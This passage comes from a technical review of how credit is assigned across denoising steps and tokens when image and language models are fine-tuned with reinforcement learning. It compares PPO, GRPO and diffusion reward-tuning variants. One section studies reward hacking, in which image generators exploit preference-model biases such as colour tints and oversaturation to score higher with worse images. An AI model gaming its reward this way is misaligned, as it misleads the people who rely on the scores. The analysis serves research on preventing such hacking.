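The ranking supports Wu and colleagues, but the numbers are very different from theirs. DRaFT-LV's error fell from 0.765 in the first experiment to 0.418 in the rerun, although it still credited only the last step. DRTune's error rose from 0.055 to 0.207. The rerun used about 50% more processor time and replaced CLIPScore with a mixture of HPSv2 and PickScore to keep images close to their prompts. The extra time may have let DRaFT-LV's slow progress accumulate, and a stronger pull from the preference scores may have stopped DRTune from making its images as symmetric as it could.

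DRaFT-LV gives the early steps no direct credit, so any change in the layout they produce must have come from spillover. The error alone is not enough to tell whether the model learned to start with symmetric compositions or to blend mirrored details into lopsided ones. Either way, last-step training taught the model substantial symmetry in the rerun and very little in the original.

Only part of ShortFT's lead over DRTune comes from its separate corrections. When Guo and colleagues removed them, the error rose to 0.187, still slightly below DRTune's. They attribute DRTune's weaker result to its biased gradient. The comparison is consistent with that explanation, but ShortFT also uses a different training schedule, and a gap of 0.02 between single runs is small.

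### What a cleaner experiment would hold fixed

DRTune differs from the late-step methods in which steps it credits, how it computes the gradient, and how many updates it completes in two hours. No method in either comparison combined a blocked input with credit for the late steps only, so the effect of which steps are credited can't be separated from the effects of the other two differences.

To isolate the effect of which steps receive credit, a researcher could train the same model several times with the same sampler, symmetry reward and prompt regulariser, blocking gradients through the network's input and crediting five steps in every run. The credited steps would be the last five, the first five, or five spread over the chain. Each version would need its own learning rate, since the multipliers in DRTune's formula make some steps count more than others, and the runs should be compared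 after equal numbers of updates as well as equal time. Repeating them with separate weights for early and late steps would show how much of the late-step result depends on late-step training also changing what the network does at early steps.

It would also help to measure symmetry during generation by applying the mirror test to the image the model predicts after 10%, 20% and 50% of the steps. The predictions would already be more symmetric at the 20% mark if late-step training had changed the composition, but would improve only near the end if it had just taught the model to hide the mismatch.

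## Photorealism: early-step and late-step training compared on one image model

Reward models that predict human preferences for images have biases that a generator can exploit. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. A generator that learns to exploit these biases gets higher scores for worse images, which is a form of reward hacking. Shen and colleagues argue that crediting only the late denoising steps encourages it. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on early steps, late steps and all steps, and annotators picked the late-trained model's image as the worst of the three 77% of the time. But most of the realism that their full method added came with a change to the reward, and reward hacking also occurs with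 methods that credit the whole generation.

### How Direct-Align rewards an early step

A reward model needs a reasonably clean image. ReFL's one-step jump provides one from a late step, but from an early step the result is too inaccurate to score. Shen and colleagues' method, Direct-Align, starts from a finished image instead:

1. Generate an image x₀ with the current model.
2. Add random noise ε and keep a record of it. The noisy image is xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε.
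3. Let the network estimate the noise in xₜ, and use the estimate to remove a small amount, Δ, of it.
4. Remove the remaining σₜ − Δ using the recorded ε, and score the result.

If ε_θ is the network's estimate, the recovered image is

x̂₀ = (xₜ − Δ·ε_θ(xₜ) − (σₜ − Δ)·ε) / αₜ = x₀ + (Δ/αₜ)·(ε − ε_θ(xₜ))

This is the finished image plus a small fraction of the network's error. ReFL's jump gives the same expression with σₜ in place of Δ. At a noise level of 0.95, with Δ = 0.025, Direct-Align therefore makes the error 38 times smaller than ReFL does. In Shen and colleagues' examples, the recovered images show the coarse structure at that noise level, and a quarter of the way through generation they are almost indistinguishable from the originals. Nearly all of this clarity comes from the formula, so it doesn't show that the network can recover the picture from the noise. With Δ = 0, the formula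 would return the original exactly, leaving nothing to train.

Each early step gets direct credit from a single pass through the network, so the gradient doesn't involve a long product of matrices that could explode. But the gradient is approximate, as in DRTune, because the recorded noise stands in for all the later steps. It shows how to adjust a composition the model has already chosen, and carries little information about entirely different ones.

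Direct-Align repeats the procedure at several noise levels for each image and adds up the rewards. It gives late steps less weight to limit reward hacking, whereas ordinary discounting gives them more.

### Three runs on different noise levels

To compare early and late training, Shen and colleagues switched this discount off and used PickScore as the reward. They trained one model on the first 25% of noise levels, one on the last 25%, and one on the whole range. For each of 200 prompts, annotators saw one image from each model, looked for signs of hacking such as too much saturation, too much smoothness or too little detail, and marked the worst image as hacked.

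| Noise levels in training | Share of "hacked" marks |
|---|---|
| First 25% (early) | 6% |
| All | 17% |
| Last 25% (late) | 77% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they measure how often each model produced the worst of three images, not how many of its images had visible faults. Random marking would give each model about 33%, and the late-trained model is far above this. The full-range model's 17%, which Shen and colleagues call considerable, is hard to interpret because annotators usually marked the late-trained image, so faults in the other two rarely counted. When annotators chose one of those two, they chose the full-range image about three times out of four, which suggests that including the late steps made images look more processed.

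A larger problem is that the three models may have changed by different amounts. A model that had barely learned anything would rarely look over-processed. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the first checkpoint where each reaches the same reward, because hacking gets worse as optimisation continues. Shen and colleagues do not report the PickScore that each of their three runs reached, so the early run may have avoided hacking partly because it improved the reward less.

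### Why late steps might encourage hacking

Shen and colleagues argue that training with credit for late steps only can raise the reward mainly by changing texture and colour, where reward models have exploitable biases. They suggest that the late-trained model overfitted to PickScore's bias toward smooth images. There is less room for this at an early step, because the prediction there contains little fine texture to smooth away.

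This explains excessive smoothness better than it explains a reddish tint. A tint over the whole picture is a very coarse pattern, so it should emerge in the early steps. Training on late steps probably changed the model's early steps too, as it did in Clark and colleagues' experiments. Shen and colleagues did not switch the new weights on and off during generation, so their comparison shows the effect of giving credit to late steps but not which steps produced the over-processed look.

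In the instructions that accompany their code, Shen and colleagues recommend training on the early-to-middle steps. They write that training too late encourages reward hacking through colour, while training on the very earliest steps, at noise levels above 0.99, distorts the image's structure.

In *Explore or Converge?* (2026), Yan, Peng and colleagues describe a newer method that also does not apply the preference reward to late steps. It divides generation into three stages. Early steps are rewarded for moving away from the initial noise, middle steps receive the preference reward and a bonus for exploration, and late steps are rewarded for staying close to what the original model would have produced. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6. The HPSv2 score, which was not part of the training reward, was 0.280 for the original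 model and 0.278 after training with the three-stage method. It fell to 0.266 with the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues, which gives every step the same final reward.

In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, adding the late-stage rule to the middle-stage one raised the prompt-match score from 0.239 to 0.244, although one measure of diversity fell slightly. This supports Shen and colleagues' concern about late steps, but the rule also pulls those steps towards the original model as well as removing their credit. Yan and colleagues disagree with Shen's group about the early steps, which they consider too noisy for the final reward to be a useful guide.

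### Realism came mostly from a different reward

Shen and colleagues also compared complete methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. These included DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, and their own full method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimization), which combines Direct-Align with a changed reward. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale.

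| Method | Steps with direct credit | HPSv2.1 | Realism rated excellent | Realism rated good or excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | | 0.289 | 8.2% | 64.3% |
| ReFL | One late step | 0.298 | 5.5% | 47.3% |
| DRaFT-LV | The last | 0.296 | 8.3% | 50.9% |
| DanceGRPO | Across the generation | 0.297 | 5.3% | 38.1% |
| Direct-Align | Early and late, with late steps discounted | 0.294 | 5.9% | 61.6% |
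| SRPO | Early and late, with a changed reward | 0.289 | 38.9% | 80.9% |

Direct-Align's images were rated excellent 5.9% of the time, about the same as ReFL's and less often than the original model's, so this measure provides no evidence that crediting early steps helped. The share rated good or excellent fell by less than 3 points with Direct-Align, compared with 17 for ReFL and 13 for DRaFT-LV. Training on early steps and discounting late ones may therefore have prevented most of the loss of realism, but it did not make the images more realistic than the original model's. Direct-Align also raised HPSv2.1 by only 0.005, compared with 0.009 for ReFL and 0.007 for DRaFT-LV, so some of the difference may again come from weaker optimisation.

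SRPO changes what the reward measures. The reward model scores each image twice, once with words for a desired look, such as "realistic", added to the prompt, and once with words for an unwanted look. The reward is the difference:

r = score(image, prompt + desired look) − score(image, prompt + unwanted look)

If a reddish tint raises both scores equally, the difference between them doesn't change, so training doesn't reinforce the tint. In the full method, the network removes a little noise before the first score and adds a little back before the second, which lets a developer apply the reward and the penalty at different noise levels.

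With this reward, annotators rated 38.9% of images excellent for realism, compared with 5.9% for Direct-Align. The ordinary HPSv2.1 score was the same as before training. SRPO pursued a different goal, much closer to what the annotators were judging, rather than raising the old reward more effectively. It also used 5.3 processor-hours to Direct-Align's 16, which left less time for overfitting. The gap may look larger than it would in separate ratings, because annotators were instructed to mark an image down for faults relative to the other images, so SRPO's realistic images could have lowered the ratings of the rest.

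Shen and colleagues treat the penalty as essential in the instructions for their code. They advise developers who reimplement the method to switch off the part that carries the penalty and check for hacking, which "likely indicates correct implementation". The choice of steps still mattered with the new reward, since removing either the early-step training or the late-step discount made the images more oversaturated and less natural.

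Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) also trace the problem to the reward model in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They use the same known-noise technique and train at noise levels drawn evenly from the whole range. Before fine-tuning the generator, they learn a correction to the reward model's representation of the prompt, meant to cancel the reward model's bias towards glossy images. The corrected reward gave better results than the uncorrected one on every measure they compared. Because the choice of steps stayed the same, this comparison is more direct evidence for the effect of the reward than the one between Direct-Align and SRPO.

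### Hacking when every step receives credit

Methods that credit the whole generation do not seem to suffer less from reward hacking, which suggests that late-only credit is not its main cause. DanceGRPO, which credits every step, had the lowest realism in Shen and colleagues' comparison. *GARDO* (2025) reports that Flow-GRPO, which also credits every step, visibly hacked HPSv2 on FLUX.1-dev as training continued, adding unwanted details to the images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found high-scoring images with unrealistic artefacts under every kind of reward it tested, including rewards for matching the prompt.

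Deng and colleagues, who reward each denoising step for its own gain, warn that this more precise signal may make a model more likely to overfit the reward model. *LeapAlign*, which can credit any step, stops optimising an image's reward once it passes a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the ImageReward score from 1.51 to 1.39 and slightly lowered even the HPSv2.1 score used for training, so the method still needed a limit on optimisation despite crediting early steps.

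### Objects and relations in the prompt

Training on late steps also seemed to make the model worse at following prompts. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the GenEval score fell from 0.678 to 0.656 with ReFL and 0.636 with DRaFT-LV, but only to 0.668 with Direct-Align and 0.665 with SRPO. But the score fell furthest, to 0.585, with DanceGRPO, which credits steps across the generation.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same base model. With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.522 for DanceGRPO, 0.517 for Flow-GRPO and 0.623 for SRPO. When they added a reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO recovered to 0.636 and SRPO to 0.659. A reward that depends too little on the prompt can thus damage composition even when the early steps receive credit.

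The choice of training prompts can reverse the result for late-step methods. *LeapAlign* trained FLUX.1-dev with the same HPSv2.1 reward but used GenEval-style prompts. With these prompts, ReFL raised the GenEval score from 0.654 to about 0.70, and DRTune, which also credits early steps, reached only 0.710. So crediting only a late step does not necessarily make a model worse at following prompts. In the sample images, though, ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept the layout close to the original model's. *LeapAlign*'s own method changed the layout substantially and scored 0.742 on GenEval.

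*LeapAlign* also tested its method with credit restricted to the later half of the noise range, and GenEval scores were lower than with credit drawn from the whole range. This test isolates the choice of steps better than the comparisons between methods do, and it suggests that assigning credit to early steps helps a model compose the scene its prompt describes.

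## Long reasoning in language models: when the reward fades before the first tokens

The image models above took 25 to 50 steps to finish an output, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a program checks its answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual policy-gradient method for language models, typically fades that single reward by 5% per token, so almost none of it reaches the start of a long solution. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that PPO with its usual settings shortened a model's answers and lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics. The early tokens still received credit, but from a second network's mistaken predictions of the reward. After the researchers corrected those predictions, accuracy rose far above ordinary PPO's, even though the reward still faded before it reached most tokens.

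### PPO and its critic

PPO trains two networks. The policy is the language model itself. The critic reads the unfinished answer and predicts V(sₜ), the reward still to come, where sₜ is the text before token t. One round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and a checker scores them.
2. The critic predicts the reward at every position in every answer.
3. The trainer combines scores and predictions into an advantage Âₜ for each token.
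4. The policy makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Clipping ignores a token once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction, often by 20%.
5. The critic learns to predict the rewards better.

Unlike GRPO, PPO can give different tokens in an answer different amounts of credit. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the model writes a particular line, that line probably helped.

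### Generalized advantage estimation

The change in the critic's prediction at one token, plus any reward that arrives there, is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Adding up k of these changes gives an estimate that looks further ahead, because the predictions in between cancel:

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = (rewards over the next k tokens) + V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ).

A small k relies on the critic, while a large k relies on rewards that actually arrived, which are noisier. Generalized advantage estimation averages over every k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time:

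Âₜ = (1 − λ)(Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λÂₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Âₜ⁽³⁾ + …).

The term δₜ appears in every estimate, so its total weight is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. The next term, δₜ₊₁, is missing from the first estimate and ends up with weight λ. Continuing in this way gives

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A reward at the last token therefore reaches a token n places earlier with weight λⁿ.

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
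|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 1 |

The critic takes over the weight that the reward loses. If the only reward is R, n tokens later, the formula becomes

Âₜ = λⁿR + (1 − λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₙ)] − V(sₜ).

The weights on the real reward R and on the critic's later predictions add up to 1. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end gets 0.6% of its weight from the real reward and 99.4% from the critic. The truncated image methods left out the terms for early steps, whereas here the early terms keep their full size but depend mostly on the critic.

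Schulman and colleagues point out that λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas discounting with γ biases it even when the critic is accurate. In the earlier example with two choices, an accurate critic would predict 0.37 at the start, 0.3 after plan A and 0.5 after plan B. The early choice would then get −0.07 for A and +0.13 for B, which is the correct credit, even with λ = 0. If the critic predicted 0.37 everywhere, the early choice would get no credit at λ = 0.

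In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99. The robot received a reward at every step, and its policy and critic both started untrained. Language-model trainers adopted a similar default, λ = 0.95, for a task where the reward comes only once and the policy already works well.

### Why the answers became shorter

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter language model. They first showed it a few dozen examples of the format, long reasoning followed by an answer. They then ran PPO on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some constructed ones, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The test problems came from the two most recent years.

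Accuracy began to fall as soon as training started, and the responses became much shorter. The checker examined only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short solutions. The cause had to lie in the advantages. When the researchers plotted these by token position, they found a positive bias that was larger for earlier tokens.

They trace this to the critic's initialization. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, since both networks read text and output a number. But a reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off early, so as a critic it predicts a low reward at the start and a higher one as the answer gets longer. An accurate critic's predictions would not rise on average, because the chance of success goes up after some tokens and down after others. The biased critic made continuing to write look like progress.

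Yuan and colleagues say that this error builds up along the answer, but with λ = 0.95 it can do so over only about 20 tokens. If the predictions rose steadily, training would therefore favour all tokens equally except the last few dozen. Yuan and colleagues observed that early tokens were favoured, so the predictions probably rose fastest near the start. Training would then encourage the openings of answers more than the later stretches, where a reasoning model checks and revises its work, and this would make short answers more likely.

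The second cause they gave was the fading reward, which kept the critic from correcting its errors. PPO usually trains the critic towards Âₜ + V(sₜ), the same mixture of faded reward and later predictions. Near the start of a long answer, the critic therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions for slightly later tokens. With λ = 0.95, those tokens are about 20 positions ahead on average, so if the critic learned each position separately, information from the end of a 4,000-token answer would need about 200 rounds of training to reach the start. A neural network generalises between positions, which should speed this up, but the policy was getting worse in the meantime.

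The first tokens still changed when the reward stopped reaching them, because PPO kept training them, mostly on the critic's errors.

### Correcting the critic

Yuan and colleagues call their corrected method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). It has two remedies:

1. Before training the policy, they freeze it, let it write answers, and train the critic on the actual final rewards.
2. During training, they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. The critic then learns from the full reward at every position.

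The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 on AIME, but the first figure comes from runs limited to about 8,000 tokens and the second from a run limited to about 16,000. With the shorter limit for both, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9, which is still a very large gain. The table gives AIME accuracy for the shorter limit.

| Method | Critic's starting point | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
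|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | No critic | | | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | Trained first | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | Trained first | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | Trained first | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | Trained first | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

Accuracy was about 12 points higher when the reward faded for the policy (λ = 0.95 or 0.99) than when it did not (λ = 1). Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise, because a longer horizon adds more random variation to each token's advantage.

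Their ablation, which removes one remedy at a time, is less clear. Without the separate values of λ, accuracy fell to 29.4. The run with λ = 1 for both networks has the same score, and two of the other three test scores also match. If it is the same run, the ablation removed the policy's fading and never tested a critic with faded targets. They report no score for the full method without training the critic in advance, but they did vary the length of that training. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6 with 50 steps of advance training, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Accuracy fell at 150 steps perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit. With a critic trained in advance, the answers no longer collapsed in length.

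### How credit reached the early tokens

At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct weight on tokens more than about 100 from the end. VC-PPO still beat GRPO, which gives every token the full reward. Even at λ = 0.9, where half the weight falls within the next seven tokens, VC-PPO nearly matched GRPO. A good critic can explain these results, because it learns from the full reward which unfinished solutions tend to succeed. When an early token leads to a promising solution, the critic's prediction rises at once, so a horizon of a few tokens is enough to credit that token.

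Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use any critic without adding bias. This is true of V(sₜ), which acts as a baseline, but when λ is below 1 the advantage also depends on the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those cause bias. The short horizon is therefore safe only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

Spillover from the last tokens, which still received the real reward, may also have contributed. To separate the two effects, a researcher could keep the same fading but replace the critic with one that predicts the same value at every position of an answer. Any remaining improvement in the early tokens would come from spillover.

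Long reasoning also makes it hard to train an accurate critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so the quality of an unfinished answer predicts the final reward poorly. In its comparison on the MATH test, which used a smaller model, PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, while PPO with λ = 1 came close to it. Fading hurt in that experiment but helped the policy in VC-PPO, likely because VC-PPO had trained its critic in advance and on unfaded targets.

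### VAPO: a horizon that grows with the answer

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and added five more changes to PPO. The most relevant one sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l).

This gives a λ of 0.98 for answers of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for answers of 10,000. Answers shorter than 400 tokens get a λ below 0.95, so their horizon is shorter than before.

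The method scored 60% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 50% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, on the same base model. The researchers also removed each change from the full method in turn.

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed λ for the policy | 45 |
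| Full VAPO | 60 |

This separates the two causes better than the first study did. Without advance training, the run collapsed like ordinary PPO even though the critic was learning from unfaded rewards, apparently because the critic damaged the policy before it could recover from its poor start. When the critic had a good start but faded targets, the model lost 27 points. *VAPO* attributes this loss to the reward decaying before it could improve long answers. Fading in the critic's training therefore did considerable harm, though less than the bad starting point did.

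VAPO's adaptive λ sets the policy's horizon, 1/(1 − λ), to 5% of the answer's length. In any answer of substantial length, the final reward therefore reaches the first token with a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, and VAPO still relies on the critic for nearly all of the credit to early tokens. The 15-point gain from adapting λ therefore can't be explained by the final reward reaching those tokens directly. Adapting λ lengthens the horizon for long answers, and the gain suggests that 20 tokens was too short for them.

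### When fading makes answers shorter without much harm

Shorter answers are not always worse. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that PPO with λ below 1 can favour brevity even if the critic's errors are small. The final reward contributes R(1 + λ + λ² + …) to the advantages of all tokens together, which is about R/(1 − λ) for a long answer. PPO as they analyse it averages over the T tokens of the answer, so the reward's contribution to the average is roughly

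R / (T(1 − λ)).

A correct answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets five times the average credit of one with 5,000 tokens. For a wrong answer, R is negative, and a longer answer has a smaller average penalty. PPO should then shorten answers to problems the model can solve and lengthen answers to those it cannot.

When Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on four problems it never solved, its answers grew longer as the loss fell. They then trained two models on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. Average length across four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens in the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 in the larger one. They say that accuracy held up or improved, which is true of the average only because of large gains on a multiple-choice science test. On the three mathematics tests, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points. Those losses are modest given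 that answers became a third to two thirds shorter, but fading the reward may not be needed to shorten answers, since GRPO also did so in a similar experiment.

Their result also helps explain the collapse at ByteDance. The model probably got most of the difficult training problems wrong, so this effect should have made its answers longer. They became shorter instead, which supports the explanation that the critic's bias caused the collapse.

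Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1. At λ = 1, small errors by the critic add up over the whole answer, and their PPO training became slower or unstable. The VC-PPO policy also had a weak result at λ = 1.

### Fading without a critic

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, bring λ back without training a critic. They start from another way to write PPO's gradient:

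Σₜ Âₜ∇ₜ = Σₜ δₜ(∇ₜ + λ∇ₜ₋₁ + λ²∇ₜ₋₂ + …)

Here ∇ₜ is the gradient of the log-probability of token t. The expression in brackets is an eligibility trace, a running record of past choices in which each choice's weight is multiplied by λ with every new token. When the critic's prediction changes, every choice in the record shares the credit. GRPO has no critic to supply δₜ, so Parthasarathi and colleagues replace it with the advantage of the whole answer, A, which is the same at every token.

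That substitution changes what λ does. Collecting the terms for one token, with m tokens from there to the end including itself, and ignoring clipping, gives

A(1 + λ + … + λᵐ⁻¹) = A(1 − λᵐ)/(1 − λ).

The last token has a weight of 1, and earlier tokens have more because each token receives the same reward again for every token that follows it. In a 256-token answer with λ = 0.99, the first token counts about 92 times as much as the last. The reward therefore does not fade before it reaches the first tokens, although the researchers describe the method as fading credit with distance.

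GRPO-λ beat GRPO by 1.2 to 5.8 points in average accuracy over five mathematics tests, on four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A λ of 0.99 did better than 0.98. However, the method also limits negative advantages to −0.1, which softens the penalty for wrong answers, so the gain may not come only from the traces. Most answers were capped at 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model, so the experiments did not test long reasoning. Parthasarathi and colleagues also report that training was less stable than with GRPO.

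In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the traces without the limit on negative advantages and found a less consistent benefit. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked mathematical answers.) On Qwen3 models, the traces did better than GRPO at 4 billion parameters but slightly worse at 1.7 and 8 billion. The traces did make answers shorter.

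Their own method, S-trace, changes the traces in two ways. In an ordinary trace, when clipping removes a token's own contribution to the update, it also blocks the credit from later tokens. S-trace lets that later credit through. It also gives the additional credit only to the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write, while every token keeps its ordinary GRPO credit. With λ = 0.9, an uncertain token anywhere but near the end of the response counts up to ten times as much as a routine one.

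Mou and colleagues measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The rate was higher with S-trace than with GRPO, by 1.8 points for the smallest model and 6.2 for the middle one, and the answers were shorter. For the middle model, putting extra weight on uncertain tokens gave 64.7%, compared with 61.1% when the same number of tokens were chosen at random and 58.5% for GRPO. So the gain came partly from giving some tokens extra weight and partly from choosing uncertain ones. The largest model gained 2.6 points on average over three difficult tests, but its score on one of them fell from 69.6% to 58.6%. Answers were limited to 2,048 or 3,072 tokens.

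When the researchers gave the additional credit to every token, training became unstable, with much larger gradients at λ = 0.99. Longer traces still helped up to a point. With credit to every token, the middle model solved 51.6% of the 2024 AIME problems at λ = 0.9, compared with 44.0% at λ = 0.8.

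## Weighting or masking tokens by their position in the answer

Fading by λ weakens the final reward a little more with each token back from the end of the answer. A developer can also set the weights directly, giving each token more, less or no credit depending on its position in the answer. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. Replacing an uncertain token near the start of an answer changed the model's chance of success far more than replacing one near the end. Yet extra credit for late tokens trained the model better than extra credit for early ones.

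### The replacement test and the positional bonus

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 90,000 mathematics problems. The model was most uncertain about its next token near the beginning and the end of an answer. To test how much these uncertain tokens mattered, they replaced one with the model's most likely alternative and let the model finish the answer from both versions. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), the group's earlier paper on the same experiments, reports 32 continuations from each version. The share of correct answers differed greatly between the two versions for tokens in the first 20% of an answer, but only minimally for tokens in the last 20%.

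They then added a bonus to each token's advantage:

bₜ = γ · σ(d · rₜ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ sets the size of the bonus. The position score rₜ rises from the start of the answer to the end. The bonus favours late tokens when d = 1 and early tokens when d = −1. It raises the advantage in a correct answer and makes it more negative in a wrong one.

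In the paper's final method, the score is rₜ = 15(lₜ − n), where lₜ runs from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. The paper gives n as −0.5, which would make the bonus almost identical at every position, so the intended value is probably +0.5. The bonus is then close to zero for the first quarter of the answer, half of γ at the midpoint, and close to γ for the last quarter.

In the earlier example, where two of a group's eight answers are correct, GRPO gives correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and incorrect ones −0.58. With γ = 1, the last tokens get about +2.73 and −1.58. The gap between the two advantages determines how a token's probability changes on average, since a constant added to both would cancel out. This gap grows from 2.31 to 4.31, so late tokens count nearly twice as much as before. Early tokens keep their ordinary credit, so this method shifts emphasis towards late tokens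 without truncating credit.

With γ = 1, the late bonus led to higher accuracy than the early bonus or no bonus. Answers averaged 1,146 tokens with the late bonus and 904 with the early one. Both bonuses made the model's choices more random, so Deng and colleagues used a much weaker version in their final method. They set γ to 0.1 and applied the late bonus for only 100 training steps, starting at step 200, when ordinary progress had levelled off. With γ = 0.1, the gap in the example above widens by only 9%.

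| Test (accuracy in %) | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | With late bonus | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | With late bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.30 | 20.00 | 27.08 | 33.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.40 | 17.08 | 25.00 | 22.92 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.38 | 63.44 | 67.81 | 71.56 |
| MATH500 | 80.83 | 81.33 | 86.65 | 86.52 |
| Average | 44.23 | 45.46 | 51.64 | 53.69 |

The averages rose by 1.2 and 2.1 points, but each model got worse on one of the two AIME tests. Each test has 30 problems with eight attempts per problem, so even the largest gain in the table is 16 more correct answers out of 240. A second method from the same paper ignores position and gives more weight to answers that had a high probability under the model. It did slightly better, with averages of 46.01 and 54.21. In the direct comparison, extra credit worked better at late positions than at early ones, but the gains don't show that late positions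 are the best place for it.

### Why an influential position may not need more credit

GRPO already gives early tokens the full reward, so the comparison between bonuses tests whether giving them more credit helps, not whether they need credit at all.

The replacement test also measures how much a choice matters in one answer to one problem, whereas training can improve the model only through effects that carry over to other answers. Suppose a model opens its solutions with one of two methods, each half the time. The first method's success rate is 40 percentage points higher than the second's on half of the problems and 40 points lower on the other half, and the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. Replacing the opening then changes the chance of success by 40 points every time, but using either method more often would not raise average accuracy. Suppose the model also checks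 a calculation later in half of its solutions, and that checking always adds 4 points. This choice has a tenth of the influence, but learning to check every time would raise average accuracy by 2 points. Giving the check extra credit would speed up that improvement, whereas giving it to the opening would only amplify noise.

Real openings are probably more teachable than this. But the example shows that influence and teachability can differ, and the replacement test measures only influence.

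Deng and colleagues found another difference between early and late tokens. Near the end, the model was more uncertain in wrong answers than in correct ones, perhaps because it had partly detected the error. Uncertain tokens produce larger gradients, so a late penalty can still change the model's probabilities considerably.

Their explanation is that training the later parts of an answer makes the reasoning longer, which improves accuracy. The GRPO model averaged 969 tokens on the test problems and the final late-bonus method averaged 1,121, which is consistent with this. But the experiment did not hold length fixed, so the longer answers could also be a by-product of better training. A late bonus also trains more than the late tokens, because its gradient reaches the earlier hidden states.

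### Swapping tokens between the base and trained models

Extra credit may also add little at the start of an answer because ordinary training already changes the model most there. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning: SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and DAPO, whose looser limits allow larger changes. In answers written by each trained model, the paper measured how much that model's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's at every position. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

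On average, the differences were largest near the start of an answer, smaller in the middle, and slightly larger again at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. In individual answers, however, large differences appeared sporadically throughout.

To test whether these few positions explain the gain in accuracy, the researchers let the base model write the answers but had the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models differed by more than a threshold. They also ran the test in reverse. The table gives results on AIME 2024 and counts only swaps that changed the token.

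| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | Above 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5 | Below 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | Above 44 |
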